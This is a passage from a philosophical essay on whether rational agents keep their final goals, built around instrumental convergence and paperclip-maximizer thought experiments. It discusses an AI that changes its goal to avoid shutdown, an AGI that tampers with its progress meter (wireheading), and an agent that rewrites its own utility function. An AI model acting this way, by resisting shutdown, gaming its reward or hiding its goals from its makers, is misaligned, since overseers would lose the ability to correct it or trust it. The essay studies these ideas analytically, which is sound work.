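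This is much weaker than a rule that rational agents keep their goals. Gallow also finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance and towards those that give Sia more choices later, but he thinks they give at best weak support to Bostrom's conclusion that superintelligent machines are likely to cause a catastrophe. His result also does not resolve the timing problem. In the example, the second door is worth less on average only because Sia's present desires are used to evaluate what she will do after she has lost them. Southan and colleagues say that means-rationality does not require this.

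In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin (2024) raises a different difficulty, about what it means for keeping a goal to help achieve it. He argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and he considers two kinds. On probabilistic accounts, an act promotes a goal by making its achievement more likely. On accounts based on fit, it does so, roughly, by making the world match the goal more closely. Sharadin concludes that neither kind gives the argument the support it needs, and that accepting either one undermines the argument's alarming conclusions.

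Marian's wall shows why the choice of account matters. Suppose her sister would take over if Marian lost interest, and would finish the wall with probability 0.85. Pressing the button is then no longer a necessary means, so Marian could leave it alone without violating the means–end requirement in either version. Compared with leaving it alone, pressing the button raises the probability of a blue wall from 0.85 to 0.9, so it promotes her goal. But suppose she had thought the probability was 0.5 before she knew about the button or her sister's plans. Compared with that estimate, pressing the button and leaving it alone both promote the goal. The fact that keeping a goal promotes it therefore does not yet give the agent a reason to keep it, since abandoning the goal might promote it too.

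An expected-utility maximizer avoids this particular ambiguity because it compares its options directly. Marian should press the button for the extra 0.05 if pressing it has no downside, but not if the downside is greater than 0.05 units of utility. Bostrom does not assume an expected-utility maximizer in his argument, and he leaves open how much keeping a goal must raise the chance of achieving it before a rational agent has to keep it.

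## Can there be reasons for a new final goal that the old goal does not supply?

Marian had no reason to want anything in place of a blue wall. By contrast, someone who leaves politics to devote herself to her family usually thinks she has found something better to live for. If she can be right about this even though her old goal counts against the change, then a rational agent can have a reason for a new final goal that its old one does not supply. An expected-utility maximizer cannot have such a reason, because it has no standard except U1. The dispute is about whether every rational agent is limited in this way to the standard set by its current goal.

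### The finality argument

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argued in 2020 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could decide for itself what its final goal should be. He calls the opposing view the finality argument, and attributes it to Bostrom, Omohundro and Yudkowsky, among others. He gives two versions:

1. A rational agent judges every action by its present final goal. Changing that goal makes the agent less likely to achieve it. Therefore, the agent will never change it.
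2. Only a higher goal could justify changing the final goal. By definition, no goal is higher than the final one. Therefore, the agent will never change it.

Both versions of the argument are too strong. The paperclip maximizer facing shutdown had a reason to change its final goal, and the goal itself supplied that reason. A defender can repair the argument by weakening its conclusion to the claim that a rational agent never changes its final goal for a reason that this goal does not supply. Totschnig has to refute this weaker claim.

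He disputes an assumption behind both versions, that what an agent ultimately wants is separate from what it believes about the world. He thinks beliefs affect goals in two ways. One is that an agent understands its goal in terms of its theories. If someone had instructed us to collect phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, we would have to reinterpret the instruction or give it up. De Blanc's corridor agent had a similar problem. But a defender can reply that such an agent still has its original goal and is only learning what that goal requires.

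Totschnig puts more weight on the other way. A machine with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only if it promotes something of value, so it would ask whether anything made its own goal worth pursuing. If it found nothing, it would adopt a goal it could justify. A self-driving car never asks whether its goal is worth pursuing, because it can learn only about traffic. Totschnig therefore denies that having a goal is by itself a reason to pursue it.

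Suppose a paperclip maximizer follows this reasoning and concludes that paperclips are not worth making. Dung explains in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* why it might keep making them. A machine could be better than any human at working out what it ought to do and still not care about doing it. If all it wants is paperclips, it has no motive to change its goal to match its conclusions, since doing so would usually result in fewer paperclips.

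Dung argues that moral internalism does not close this gap. In its strong form, internalism holds that nobody can sincerely judge that she ought to do something without having some motivation to do it. Dung considers an argument from Häggström that if there are moral truths, and a superintelligence would know them, then internalism guarantees that it would be motivated to act on them. Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, an internalist will say that it never really judged killing to be wrong. Internalism can therefore be true even if the machine has no motivation to spare anyone.

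The same reply works against Totschnig. His machine must be moved by discovering that its goal has no justification. He takes general intelligence to include this sensitivity, while Dung does not. Humans, the only general intelligences we know well, do revise their goals, but defenders of the finality argument say that human motives are too disorganized to include a truly final goal. Dung suggests that the nearest human equivalent may be a basic drive, such as the need for food or oxygen, which people do not revise either.

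### Learning a final goal

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, starts from the difficulty of stating a goal precisely. A machine built to make paperclips would need to know whether a C-clamp counts as one, whether something 20 nanometres long does, and whether a clip still counts if it can never hold paper because the machine has already used up all the paper and all the people. No programmer could answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal is.

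Learning requires a standard of correctness, which leads to what Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If an agent revises its final goal to meet some further standard, then that standard seems to have been its real final goal. If it has no further standard, the revision is arbitrary and the agent has learned nothing.

Petersen answers that the standard can be coherence. An agent reasons this way when it adjusts its beliefs and aims until they support one another, without treating any of them as beyond revision. For example, it would have to revise a goal that both required and prohibited clips under 20 nanometres long, or a goal of making clips from a material it had learned does not exist. Coherence can correct a goal, but Petersen thinks it is too formal to be one, so he denies the premise that only a goal can correct a goal.

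He also denies that working out what one's final goal is differs sharply from finding means to a vaguer one. When Scrooge comes to value good company more than money, we could say that he always wanted happiness and has found a better way to get it. But wanting happiness gives him almost no guidance about what to do. He still has to work out what happiness consists in, which is hard to distinguish from choosing an end.

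One of Petersen's own examples is a problem for his answer. He describes Dewey's value learner as a coherence reasoner, but that agent has a fixed higher-level goal, as the first half of Hume's dilemma implies. His answer is more plausible for an agent that can also revise how it weighs the candidate goals and has no fixed formula for doing so.

Coherence may also permit too much. Petersen acknowledges the objection that a perfectly coherent Caligula could aim to maximize suffering. To argue that coherence rules out more goals than this suggests, he uses a character whom the philosopher Sharon Street calls Hortense. She never cares about pain on a future Tuesday, but when Tuesday comes she minds pain as much as anyone. So she books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic, knowing that she will be horrified on the day and cancel it. To make sure the surgery happens, she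 might have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital.

Hortense's goals conflict over time, but coherence alone does not determine which she should change. She could start caring in advance about pain on Tuesdays, or she could make herself indifferent to it when Tuesday comes. Either would end the conflict, but the second is better by the goal she has when she books the surgery, because it saves the cost of the anaesthetic.

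Petersen then argues that a machine seeking coherence with its future selves would also have to respect the aims of its makers, and eventually those of everyone else, because there is no sharp line between one agent's goals and another's. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He admits that if someone could specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, the machine might have nothing to learn, and his argument would offer no protection.

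### Ends that consist in acquiring other ends

A person can also want to have something to pursue before she knows what it will be. In *Choosing Ends*, first published in 1994, Schmidtz (2008) calls this a maieutic end, after the Greek word for midwifery. A person achieves a maieutic end by acquiring other ends. His example is Kate, a teenager who wants a career but doesn't know which one. She settles on medicine, goes to medical school, and comes to care about being a surgeon for its own sake.

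Suppose Kate's old goal gives 10 units to having a settled career and 0 to not having one. If she commits to medicine, she has a 0.9 chance of becoming settled in it, and the same is true of law. If she commits to nothing, she has a 0.2 chance of drifting into something that suits her.

Value of committing to medicine = 0.9 × 10 = 9

Value of committing to law = 0.9 × 10 = 9

Value of committing to nothing = 0.2 × 10 = 2

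Someone choosing a career may have an old goal that gives her a reason to acquire a new final end, but no reason to prefer medicine to law. Any reason for that preference must come from something else, such as her wish to be good at what she does. Schmidtz adds that she might choose an end partly because of the attitude she expects to develop towards it. For example, a student unsure what to study could choose philosophy because she expects to come to see it as good in itself.

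Schmidtz argues that people can choose an end for one reason and pursue it for another, so Kate can choose medicine in order to have a career without pursuing it as a means to having one. Similarly, someone may cultivate a love of writing because it will help him get a university job, and still want to write after he retires. If Kate had become a surgeon only for the prestige, she would lose her reason to continue once she stopped caring about prestige. But her aim was to settle on a career. She no longer has to pursue that aim because she has achieved it, and she still has a reason to pursue medicine.

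A new end can therefore be final even if the agent acquired it because doing so served an old goal. The threatened paperclip maximizer's concern for its makers is similar. In both cases, the old goal explains why the agent acquired the new end but not why it keeps pursuing it. Neither case is a counterexample to the old-goal criterion, which concerns only the acquisition.

Schmidtz wants to show more than this, because Kate's teenage wish for a career also seems to need a justification. He suggests that having things to live for strengthens our will to survive, so a bare instinct for survival gives us a reason to find some. Once we have found them, pursuing them gives us a reason to survive. The justification then runs in a circle, and no end in it is simply given. Schmidtz does not think the circle is vicious, because each link depends on facts about human psychology. But a life devoted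 to collecting bottle tops could complete the same circle, if the collector were absorbed enough, so the circle doesn't show that one such end is better than another.

### Acting on a value not yet grasped

Agnes Callard's account of aspiration covers people who are trying to acquire a value they cannot yet fully appreciate. For example, a student who gets little from classical music may take a class because she suspects she is missing something.

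In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) presents a dilemma adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a new value follows from the values a person already has, she is only working out what she was already committed to. If it does not, it may be new, but she did not bring about the change by her own rational agency. This dilemma resembles Hume's, except that it concerns whether the change is the person's own achievement rather than whether she has learned anything.

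Someone who joins a gym to become healthier, and expects to start enjoying exercise, avoids the second half of the dilemma. Callard calls this self-cultivation, and doesn't count it as acquiring a fundamentally new value because the person already appreciates why the new taste would be worth having. The music student, however, only partly understands what she is trying to value. She acts on what Callard calls a proleptic reason, one side of which she can appreciate now, while the other she will fully understand only if she succeeds.

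The old-goal criterion uses the earlier goal to judge the later one, and Callard reverses this order. The student judges her efforts by the standard of the listener she hopes to become, so if she falls asleep during a symphony, she regards this as her own failure and not as proof that the music is dull. Her efforts can all have ordinary causes, such as what she now wants and imagines, and Callard does not suppose that the future listener causes them.

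The later self's authority cannot justify a change on its own. A recruit to a violent gang may also feel that he does not yet understand its code, practise hard, and end up sure that he was right to join. Callard rules out this case by holding that people can aspire only to what is really valuable, so nobody can aspire to be a gangster. Her account therefore requires values that do not depend on what either the earlier or the later self wants.

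*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of her book, objects that her aspirants seem to have no desire for their pursuits, only an intellectual respect for them. Many real students already enjoy some music and want to hear more in it. If this ordinary desire explains their efforts, we may not need a new type of reason.

### The Humean reply

Followers of David Hume generalize this objection. They say that whenever someone changes a final goal for a reason, a deeper desire gives the reason its force. Perhaps Scrooge was lonely, and the music student was curious or wanted to share something with her friends. The main modern source for this view is Bernard Williams's 1979 paper *Internal and External Reasons*. On a common reading, it argues as follows:

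1. If a person has a reason to do something, that reason must be able to explain her doing it.
2. It can explain this only if she could come to be motivated by deliberating soundly.
3. Deliberation has to start from motives that she already has.
4. Therefore, she has a reason only if a sound line of deliberation leads to it from her present motives.

Williams's example is Owen Wingrave, a young man in a Henry James story whose family insists he should join the army. Owen hates everything about military life. On Williams's view, the family's claim that there is a reason for him to enlist is false unless something Owen cares about would lead him to do so. Philosophers still dispute how Williams's argument is supposed to work. Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, suggests that everyone has misunderstood it, and calls it "perplexingly weak" on the standard interpretations.

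The Humean reply explains why the same considerations can move one person and not another, and why Dung's machine could win every argument about the worthlessness of paperclips and keep making them. Callard accepts that her view conflicts with Williams's. In *Proleptic Reasons*, she argues that learning to value something new is not a matter of satisfying the values one already has, so an aspirant's reasons are not internal.

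But Williams's conclusion is weaker than the old-goal criterion. He counts a person's loyalties, emotional responses and habits of evaluation as motives, along with her goals. He also allows deliberation to include imagination, which can create new desires and remove old ones. Someone might therefore start from her present motives, imagine another way of life in detail, and come to want it for its own sake. Her old motives would explain how she came to want it, but it doesn't follow that the new goal serves them. Schmidtz makes a related point when he compares the ends we start with to a launching pad rather than a foundation, since we can leave them behind once they have led us to new ones.

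The Humean has to assume that whatever makes a change reasonable must itself be a goal that the change promotes in order to get from Williams's conclusion to the old-goal criterion. A puzzle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from Lewis Carroll gives a reason to doubt this assumption. In the puzzle, someone wants to escape a fire and knows that she must jump, but does not intend to jump, because she never applies means–end reasoning to her goals. Giving her the further goal of being instrumentally rational would not help, since she would fail to take the means to that goal too.

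At least one standard of practical reasoning therefore has to operate on a person's goals without being another goal. The same is true of the paperclip maximizer, because U1 ranks outcomes by how many paperclips they contain and contains no instruction to maximize U1. Petersen claims that coherence plays a similar role. The puzzle doesn't show that he is right, but a Humean cannot dismiss his standard just because the agent doesn't desire coherence.

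The Humean reply also assumes that reasons depend on desires. If a madman's strongest desire is to start a nuclear war, a desire-based theory implies that he ought to press the button that will start it. A value-based theory presumably denies this, because nothing of value would come of the war. Someone who accepts a value-based theory can agree that Scrooge needed some prior motive to change, and still say that the worth of friendship gave him his reason. (Hume himself may not have been a Humean in this sense. Many scholars read him as denying that reason can assess actions at all, even as means.) One might also suspect that a Humean could invent a suitable deeper desire for any change after it had happened.

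### When the present self cannot judge

Some changes are hard to assess even for someone willing to rely only on her present desires. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned any other way and also changes what she cares about. One of her examples is an offer to become a vampire. Your friends who have accepted all say it is wonderful, but they cannot explain what it is like to someone who is still human. They also now have a vampire's tastes, so you can't use their enthusiasm to decide whether to become someone with those tastes.

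Paul argues that you cannot make such a choice in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and assigning it a value. She suggests that you can instead decide whether you want to discover what the new life is like, whatever that turns out to be. A Humean can accept this, because you already have the wish to discover it.

Paul's difficulty depends on what the agent cares about. Gandhi does not need to know how it would feel to enjoy killing, because he only has to predict that people would die. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer can assess a new goal by estimating how many clips would result. People cannot tell how much a later life would be worth to them mainly when they care about what their own lives will be like. *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book in The Philosophers' Magazine, notes that work on transformative experience also assumes that the person makes one decision to change and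 the rest follows from it. Callard rejects this picture because an aspirant works at the change and gradually understands better where it leads.

### Giving each self a weight

Even if you knew exactly how much your later self would value its life, you would still have to decide how much weight to give that value. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person whose values change should take a weighted average of the utilities that her past, present and future selves assign to each option, and choose the option with the highest average.

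Suppose an agent with goal U1 is considering a new goal, U2. Its present self scores both possible futures by U1. Its later self will score its life by U1 if the agent keeps its goal and by U2 if it changes.

| Option | Score for the present self | Score for the later self | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Change the goal | 4 | 20 | 12 |

With equal weights, changing the goal scores 12 and keeping it scores 10. Judged by the old goal alone, U1, the change is worse because it lowers the score from 10 to 4. If rationality requires following Pettigrew's rule, the agent has a reason for a new final goal that its old one does not supply.

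The weights need not be equal. If the present self has weight w and the later self has the rest, the change is worth 4w + 20(1 − w), which is more than 10 when w is below 0.625. Giving all the weight to the present self produces the old-goal criterion, and giving it all to the later self produces something close to the hedonistic agent. Past selves can also count. If a past self shared U1 and all three selves have equal weight, changing is worth (4 + 4 + 20)/3, or about 9.3, and the agent should keep its goal. Whether the agent should change its goal therefore depends on how we divide a life into selves, as well as on how much weight each self gets.

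A Humean will ask why the agent should use the rule. If it cares about what its later selves will want, U1 should already include this concern, and the scores of 10 and 4 are wrong. If it does not care, U1 gives it no reason to let a later self outvote it. The rule supplies an independent reason only if disregarding one's other selves is irrational whatever one now wants.

The calculation also requires the two selves to measure utility on the same scale. If we halve every number in U2, the later self scores the change at 10 instead of 20, and the average falls from 12 to 7. The agent should then keep its goal, even though halving the numbers does not change what its later self would want.

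For people, we might find a common unit in something that both selves care about equally. If a day of pain is as bad for one self as for the other, we could ask how many such days each would endure to get what it wants. This would not work if the change also affected how much the person minded pain, or for two machines that shared no concerns. We could instead set each function's best possible outcome at 1 and its worst at 0. This makes the numbers comparable by stipulation, but it assumes that both selves have the same amount at stake.

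It also rewards goals that are easy to satisfy. Suppose a paperclip maximizer could make at most 100 clips and expects to make 40. If it adopts the new goal that there be at least one paperclip, it will make one clip and stop.

Keep the goal: (0.4 + 0.4)/2 = 0.4

Change the goal: (0.01 + 1)/2 = 0.505

With equal weights, the machine changes its goal and makes 1 clip instead of 40. It would change its goal whenever it expected to make 50 clips or fewer. The present self would need a weight of at least about 0.61 to prevent the change in this example. One could also exclude goals that are not worth having, but this requires, as Callard's account does, a standard of worth that does not come from any of the selves.

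The rule is more attractive when the change will happen anyway. Suppose a woman of thirty has no interest in gardening but knows she will love it at seventy. If she saves nothing, a real person will go without a garden, so it seems reasonable to give that person's wishes some weight now. The machine's case is different because an agent satisfied with one clip will exist only if the machine creates it. If the machine keeps its goal, no later self will be disappointed.

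## Could any change of goal fail to count as preservation?

If a Humean can explain any change of goal by inventing a deeper desire afterwards, no change can prove the Humean wrong, but we also can't use the theory to predict what will happen next. The claim that every rational change of goal serves the old goal could have the same problem. If we decide what the old goal was only after seeing what the agent did, we can always find one that the change served.

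### A goal that fits any behaviour

There is a mechanical way to find such a goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that, at least for agents that cannot modify themselves, every policy is optimal by some utility function. For a policy π, define

uπ(history) = 1 if the latest action is the one that π selects, and 0 otherwise

An agent that follows π gets 1, the maximum, at every step. Everitt and colleagues use this function to show that an agent can bring about any change in its future policy just by changing its utility function. Someone who wants to explain away a change of goal can use the same function just as well.

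Suppose a machine makes paperclips for three days and thumbtacks from the fourth day on. Let π be the policy of doing exactly that. The machine gets a perfect score on uπ every day. With a discount factor of 0.9, its total is 10, the most any agent could get. We can then say that it never changed its goal, because it always wanted to make paperclips for three days and then thumbtacks. If its battery had run out on the fourth day, we could have said that it always wanted to make paperclips for three days and then stop.

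We can't use this function to predict anything, because we derive it from the behaviour. Suppose the machine makes either clips or tacks each day. After the fourth day, it could spend the next ten days in 2^10 = 1024 ways. Each is part of a policy that fits the record so far, and each policy has a matching utility function by which the machine has acted perfectly up to now.

Even this device does not quite show that the change served the old goal. Suppose the machine started with uπ and replaced it on the third night with a function that counts tacks. It would have made tacks anyway if it had kept uπ, so both options were worth 10, and the change did not produce the gain that the old-goal criterion requires. To give the machine a reason to change, the invented goal has to reward the rewriting itself, with 1 for replacing the function that night and 0 for leaving it alone. Everitt and colleagues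 exclude such goals by assuming modification-independence. If we allow them, any change can be what the agent wanted most.

### The machine that tampers with its meter

Miller and colleagues redescribe a goal in this way themselves. They imagine an AGI with the final goal X and a memory unit, the "utilometer", that measures its progress on X. The AGI discovers that it can raise the reading directly instead of promoting X. This looks like a counterexample to the old-goal criterion, since tampering does nothing for X. They reply that the AGI's final goal was a high utilometer reading all along, and that promoting X was only a means to it.

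They reason that an agent judges a change by its old goal, and that tampering is pointless by the standard of X, so the old goal wasn't X. The inference is valid, but it assumes the old-goal criterion, so the case cannot also be evidence for that criterion.

Scientists sometimes have good reason to protect a theory this way. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's law of gravity and inferred that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846, they found Neptune close to where the calculations had placed it. When Mercury also strayed, they inferred another planet, but nobody found it, and the error turned out to be in Newton's law. The claim that the tampering machine has a hidden goal needs a similar check.

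On the rival account, the machine did want X but judged its future differently, as the hedonistic agent does. Everitt and colleagues use "wireheading" only for interfering with the evidence or reward that an agent receives, and distinguish this from rewriting the function that scores those inputs. Miller and colleagues use the word for both. Miller and colleagues' redescription fits tampering with the meter better than it fits rewriting the function, because a machine that values the reading can tamper with the meter and keep its goal.

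Let X be the number of paperclips. Watching the machine at work would not tell us which account is right, because until it finds a way to tamper, making clips is the best way to raise the reading. It would be more useful to know what it did when the meter was broken. If it stopped making clips until it had mended the meter, it probably cared about the reading. We could also make it two offers, each of which would cost it a few clips:

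1. We set the meter to its maximum and leave the utility function alone.
2. We replace the utility function with one that is always fully satisfied, and disconnect the meter so that it reads zero.

| What the machine values | Function it uses to judge the future | First offer | Second offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter reading | The present one | Accept | Refuse |
| Clips | The one it will have at the time | Refuse | Accept |
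| Clips | The present one | Refuse | Refuse |
| Meter reading | The one it will have at the time | Accept | Accept |

It might be possible to answer the question from the code, without any offers. Designers who build a standard reinforcement learner, whose utility is its reward, give it the reading as its goal even if they hope for clips. Miller and colleagues' account would then be right, for a reason that does not depend on the old-goal criterion.

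### Lincoln's piglets

The much older debate about psychological egoism, the view that people ultimately pursue only their own interests, raises the same problem. Feinberg (1978), in *Psychological Egoism*, tells a story, perhaps apocryphal, in which Abraham Lincoln defends this view to a fellow passenger on a coach. Lincoln then stops the coach to rescue some piglets from a swamp. When his companion asks how that was selfish, Lincoln replies that he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them there.

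Feinberg argues that egoists tend to confuse the claim that people always act on their own motives with the claim that those motives are always selfish. The first is true by definition, so it cannot establish the second, which is a claim about what people are like. Whether a motive is selfish depends on what it aims at, not on whose it is. The eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler made a similar complaint in a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism*. If every desire counts as self-love because it is one's own, he wrote, "no creature whatever can possibly act but merely from self-love".

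The argument about goals has a similar gap. The old-goal criterion is true of expected-utility maximizers almost by definition, so we can't apply it to a particular change until we have said what U1 is. If U1 counts clips, the change meets the criterion only if the agent expects more clips from it, and the agent might not expect that.

Butler also argued that the pleasure of getting something usually depends on already wanting it. If we had no appetite for food, eating would please us no more than swallowing a stone. Likewise, Feinberg says, Lincoln could not have got peace of mind from rescuing piglets he cared nothing about, so the selfish explanation depends on the unselfish one. The policy-matching function depends on the ordinary goal in much the same way. To know what uπ rewards when the machine runs out of wire, we have to know what the machine would do then. We can work that out if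 we know that it wants clips, but uπ doesn't help us.

Feinberg is more patient with cynics who say that every apparently kind act hides a selfish motive. He thinks they make no logical mistake, since people often do deceive themselves, but they need far more evidence than they have. The evidence can also be hard to interpret. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that children as young as 14 months spontaneously help people who seem to be in need, probably before they could have learned that helping others benefits the helper, but an egoist can still answer that the children were born believing this.

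Fieser's *Egoism vs. Altruism* (2001) lists two separate objections to egoism: that it is merely true by definition and that it is unfalsifiable. Explaining a change of goal with uπ is open to the first objection. Attributing a hidden goal to the tampering machine is open to the second, unless someone says what would show that the machine did not have that goal.

### Stable tastes

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the economists Stigler and Becker (1977) try to explain changing behaviour by unchanging preferences without making the explanation empty. They propose that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". When behaviour changes, economists should look for a change in prices or incomes. Stigler and Becker call this proposal an assertion about the world, not a proposition in logic, and think only successful explanations can support it.

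Stigler and Becker's first example is music. The economist Alfred Marshall had written that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker say instead that a listener's taste stays the same. She wants music appreciation, which she produces from time and skill. Listening builds her skill, so each unit of appreciation takes her less time.

Suppose a novice needs 60 minutes of listening to get one unit of music appreciation, and an experienced listener needs 20. If the novice gains experience and goes from 2 units a week to 9 because each takes less time, her weekly listening time rises from 120 minutes to 180, and she seems to have grown fonder of music. If she goes only to 4 units, her listening time falls to 80 minutes. Her listening time therefore rises only if her demand is elastic, meaning that the number of units she wants grows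 by a larger factor than the time per unit shrinks.

With heroin, the effect runs the other way, because past use reduces the euphoria that each dose produces. If a unit of euphoria used to take one dose and now takes two, a user who cuts back from 10 units to 8 goes from 10 doses to 16. Heroin use grows only if demand for euphoria is inelastic. Stigler and Becker conclude that a tax would have a relatively small effect on how much heroin addicts use, but a relatively large effect on "beneficial" addictions such as music. Economists can check this by observing what happens when prices rise. Stigler and Becker can make this prediction because they specify how past consumption affects present costs, which someone who says only that tastes have changed does not do.

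Their explanation of fashion is weaker. They attribute it to a constant desire for social distinction, or "style", and admit it sounds somewhat circular to say that people choose new things because they are new. They still predict, for example, that there will be more fashion in furniture than in housing, and none in car pistons, which nobody sees.

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, which borrows the earlier title, Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues (2014) tested whether preferences are stable, using a randomized intervention that changed people's opportunities. At any one time, people differed considerably in their attitudes to risk, competitiveness and confidence. This fits badly with the claim that tastes are similar. A defender of the claim could attribute these differences to people's circumstances, but would then have to say which circumstances.

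The philosopher Richard Bradley examines how much such a defence can explain. Bradley (2009), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, compares three accounts of why a person's preferences change. Suppose a woman stops ordering prawns:

1. She has received new information, such as a test result showing that she is allergic to them. Her fundamental beliefs and desires are the same as before.
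2. Her prior beliefs may have changed as well. For example, she may now take the same small signs of an allergy more seriously. Her fundamental desires are still the same.
3. Her fundamental desires may also have changed, so that she no longer likes prawns.

A defender of fixed tastes can use only the first two accounts. If the woman has learned nothing relevant, the defender has to suppose some other change in what she believes. Bradley objects that such suppositions may be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace, and no better constrained by evidence.

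The same trick works for goals. If a paperclip maximizer adopts a goal that leads to fewer clips, we can still say the change served its old goal by supposing that it expected more clips, perhaps because it believed that thumbtacks turn into paperclips when left in the dark. So fixing the old goal in advance doesn't prevent this if we can adjust the beliefs we attribute to the agent afterwards.

### Fixing the goal in advance

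The claim that a change served the old goal is therefore testable only under certain conditions:

1. Evidence from before the change, such as the agent's code, its design or its earlier choices, determines what U1 is.
2. Separate evidence determines what the agent expected to happen if it changed its goal and if it didn't.
3. We use the same rule for identifying an agent's goal in every case.
4. U1 and the agent's expectations together imply whether it will make the change, so that its behaviour could contradict the claim.

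Each kind of evidence about U1 has limits. Code specifies a goal only if it contains an explicit utility function, which a trained neural network usually lacks. A design document records what the makers intended, but they may have built something else. Earlier choices rule out a rival goal only if that goal would have led to different choices, and for the machine with the meter, a rival goal would usually have led to the same ones.

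A strategic change can meet all four conditions. Suppose the threatened paperclip maximizer's code shows that it counts clips, and its stored forecasts give it the same odds of survival as in the original story. These facts imply that it will adopt the mixed goal, and that it would keep its old goal if the threat were weak enough. Experimenters could run copies in different settings and let the makers see the utility functions of only some of them. The copies with hidden goals should not change, since they would gain nothing by it. If they changed as often as the others, the strategic explanation would be wrong, whereas uπ would fit either result.

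A change of goal caused by accidental damage does not count as preservation. Everitt and colleagues count it as self-modification when a Mars rover runs into a rock and damages its own computer. Suppose the rover's code tells it to collect soil samples, and it takes a shortcut because it expects to collect 12 samples instead of 10. On the way it hits a rock, and from then on it collects shiny pebbles. Its old goal and its expectations explain why it took the shortcut, but not why it now collects pebbles. Before the crash it drove past hundreds of them without stopping, which is evidence that it had not wanted them all along.

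This change of goal did not serve the old goal, but it does not refute the old-goal criterion, because the rover never chose the new goal. A defender will say that the change was not rational, which is fair as long as we settle in advance what "rational" means. If we define a rational change as one that serves the old goal, the claim that all rational changes serve the old goal is trivially true. If we define it as one that the agent chose after comparing what it expected from each option, the claim could be false.

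The chess agent that sets its utility function to a constant 1 is a harder case because it may well have compared its options. Its code defines U1 as the reward it receives, and replacing the function is a loss by that standard. If the agent expected this loss and replaced the function anyway, the change fails the test, and the defender cannot dismiss it as an accident.

The defender could still say that the agent's real goal was to be satisfied. The code might support this. If the program describes a hedonistic agent, anyone who read it beforehand could have predicted the replacement. But the third condition then requires us to define every agent's goal as whatever its whole program maximizes. By this rule, the threatened paperclip maximizer still changed its goal, since its program used to maximize clips and now maximizes a mixture. The chess agent did not change its goal, because its program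 pursued satisfaction before and after the replacement. The rule also implies that its designers never gave it the goal of earning rewards at chess, so it had no such goal to preserve.
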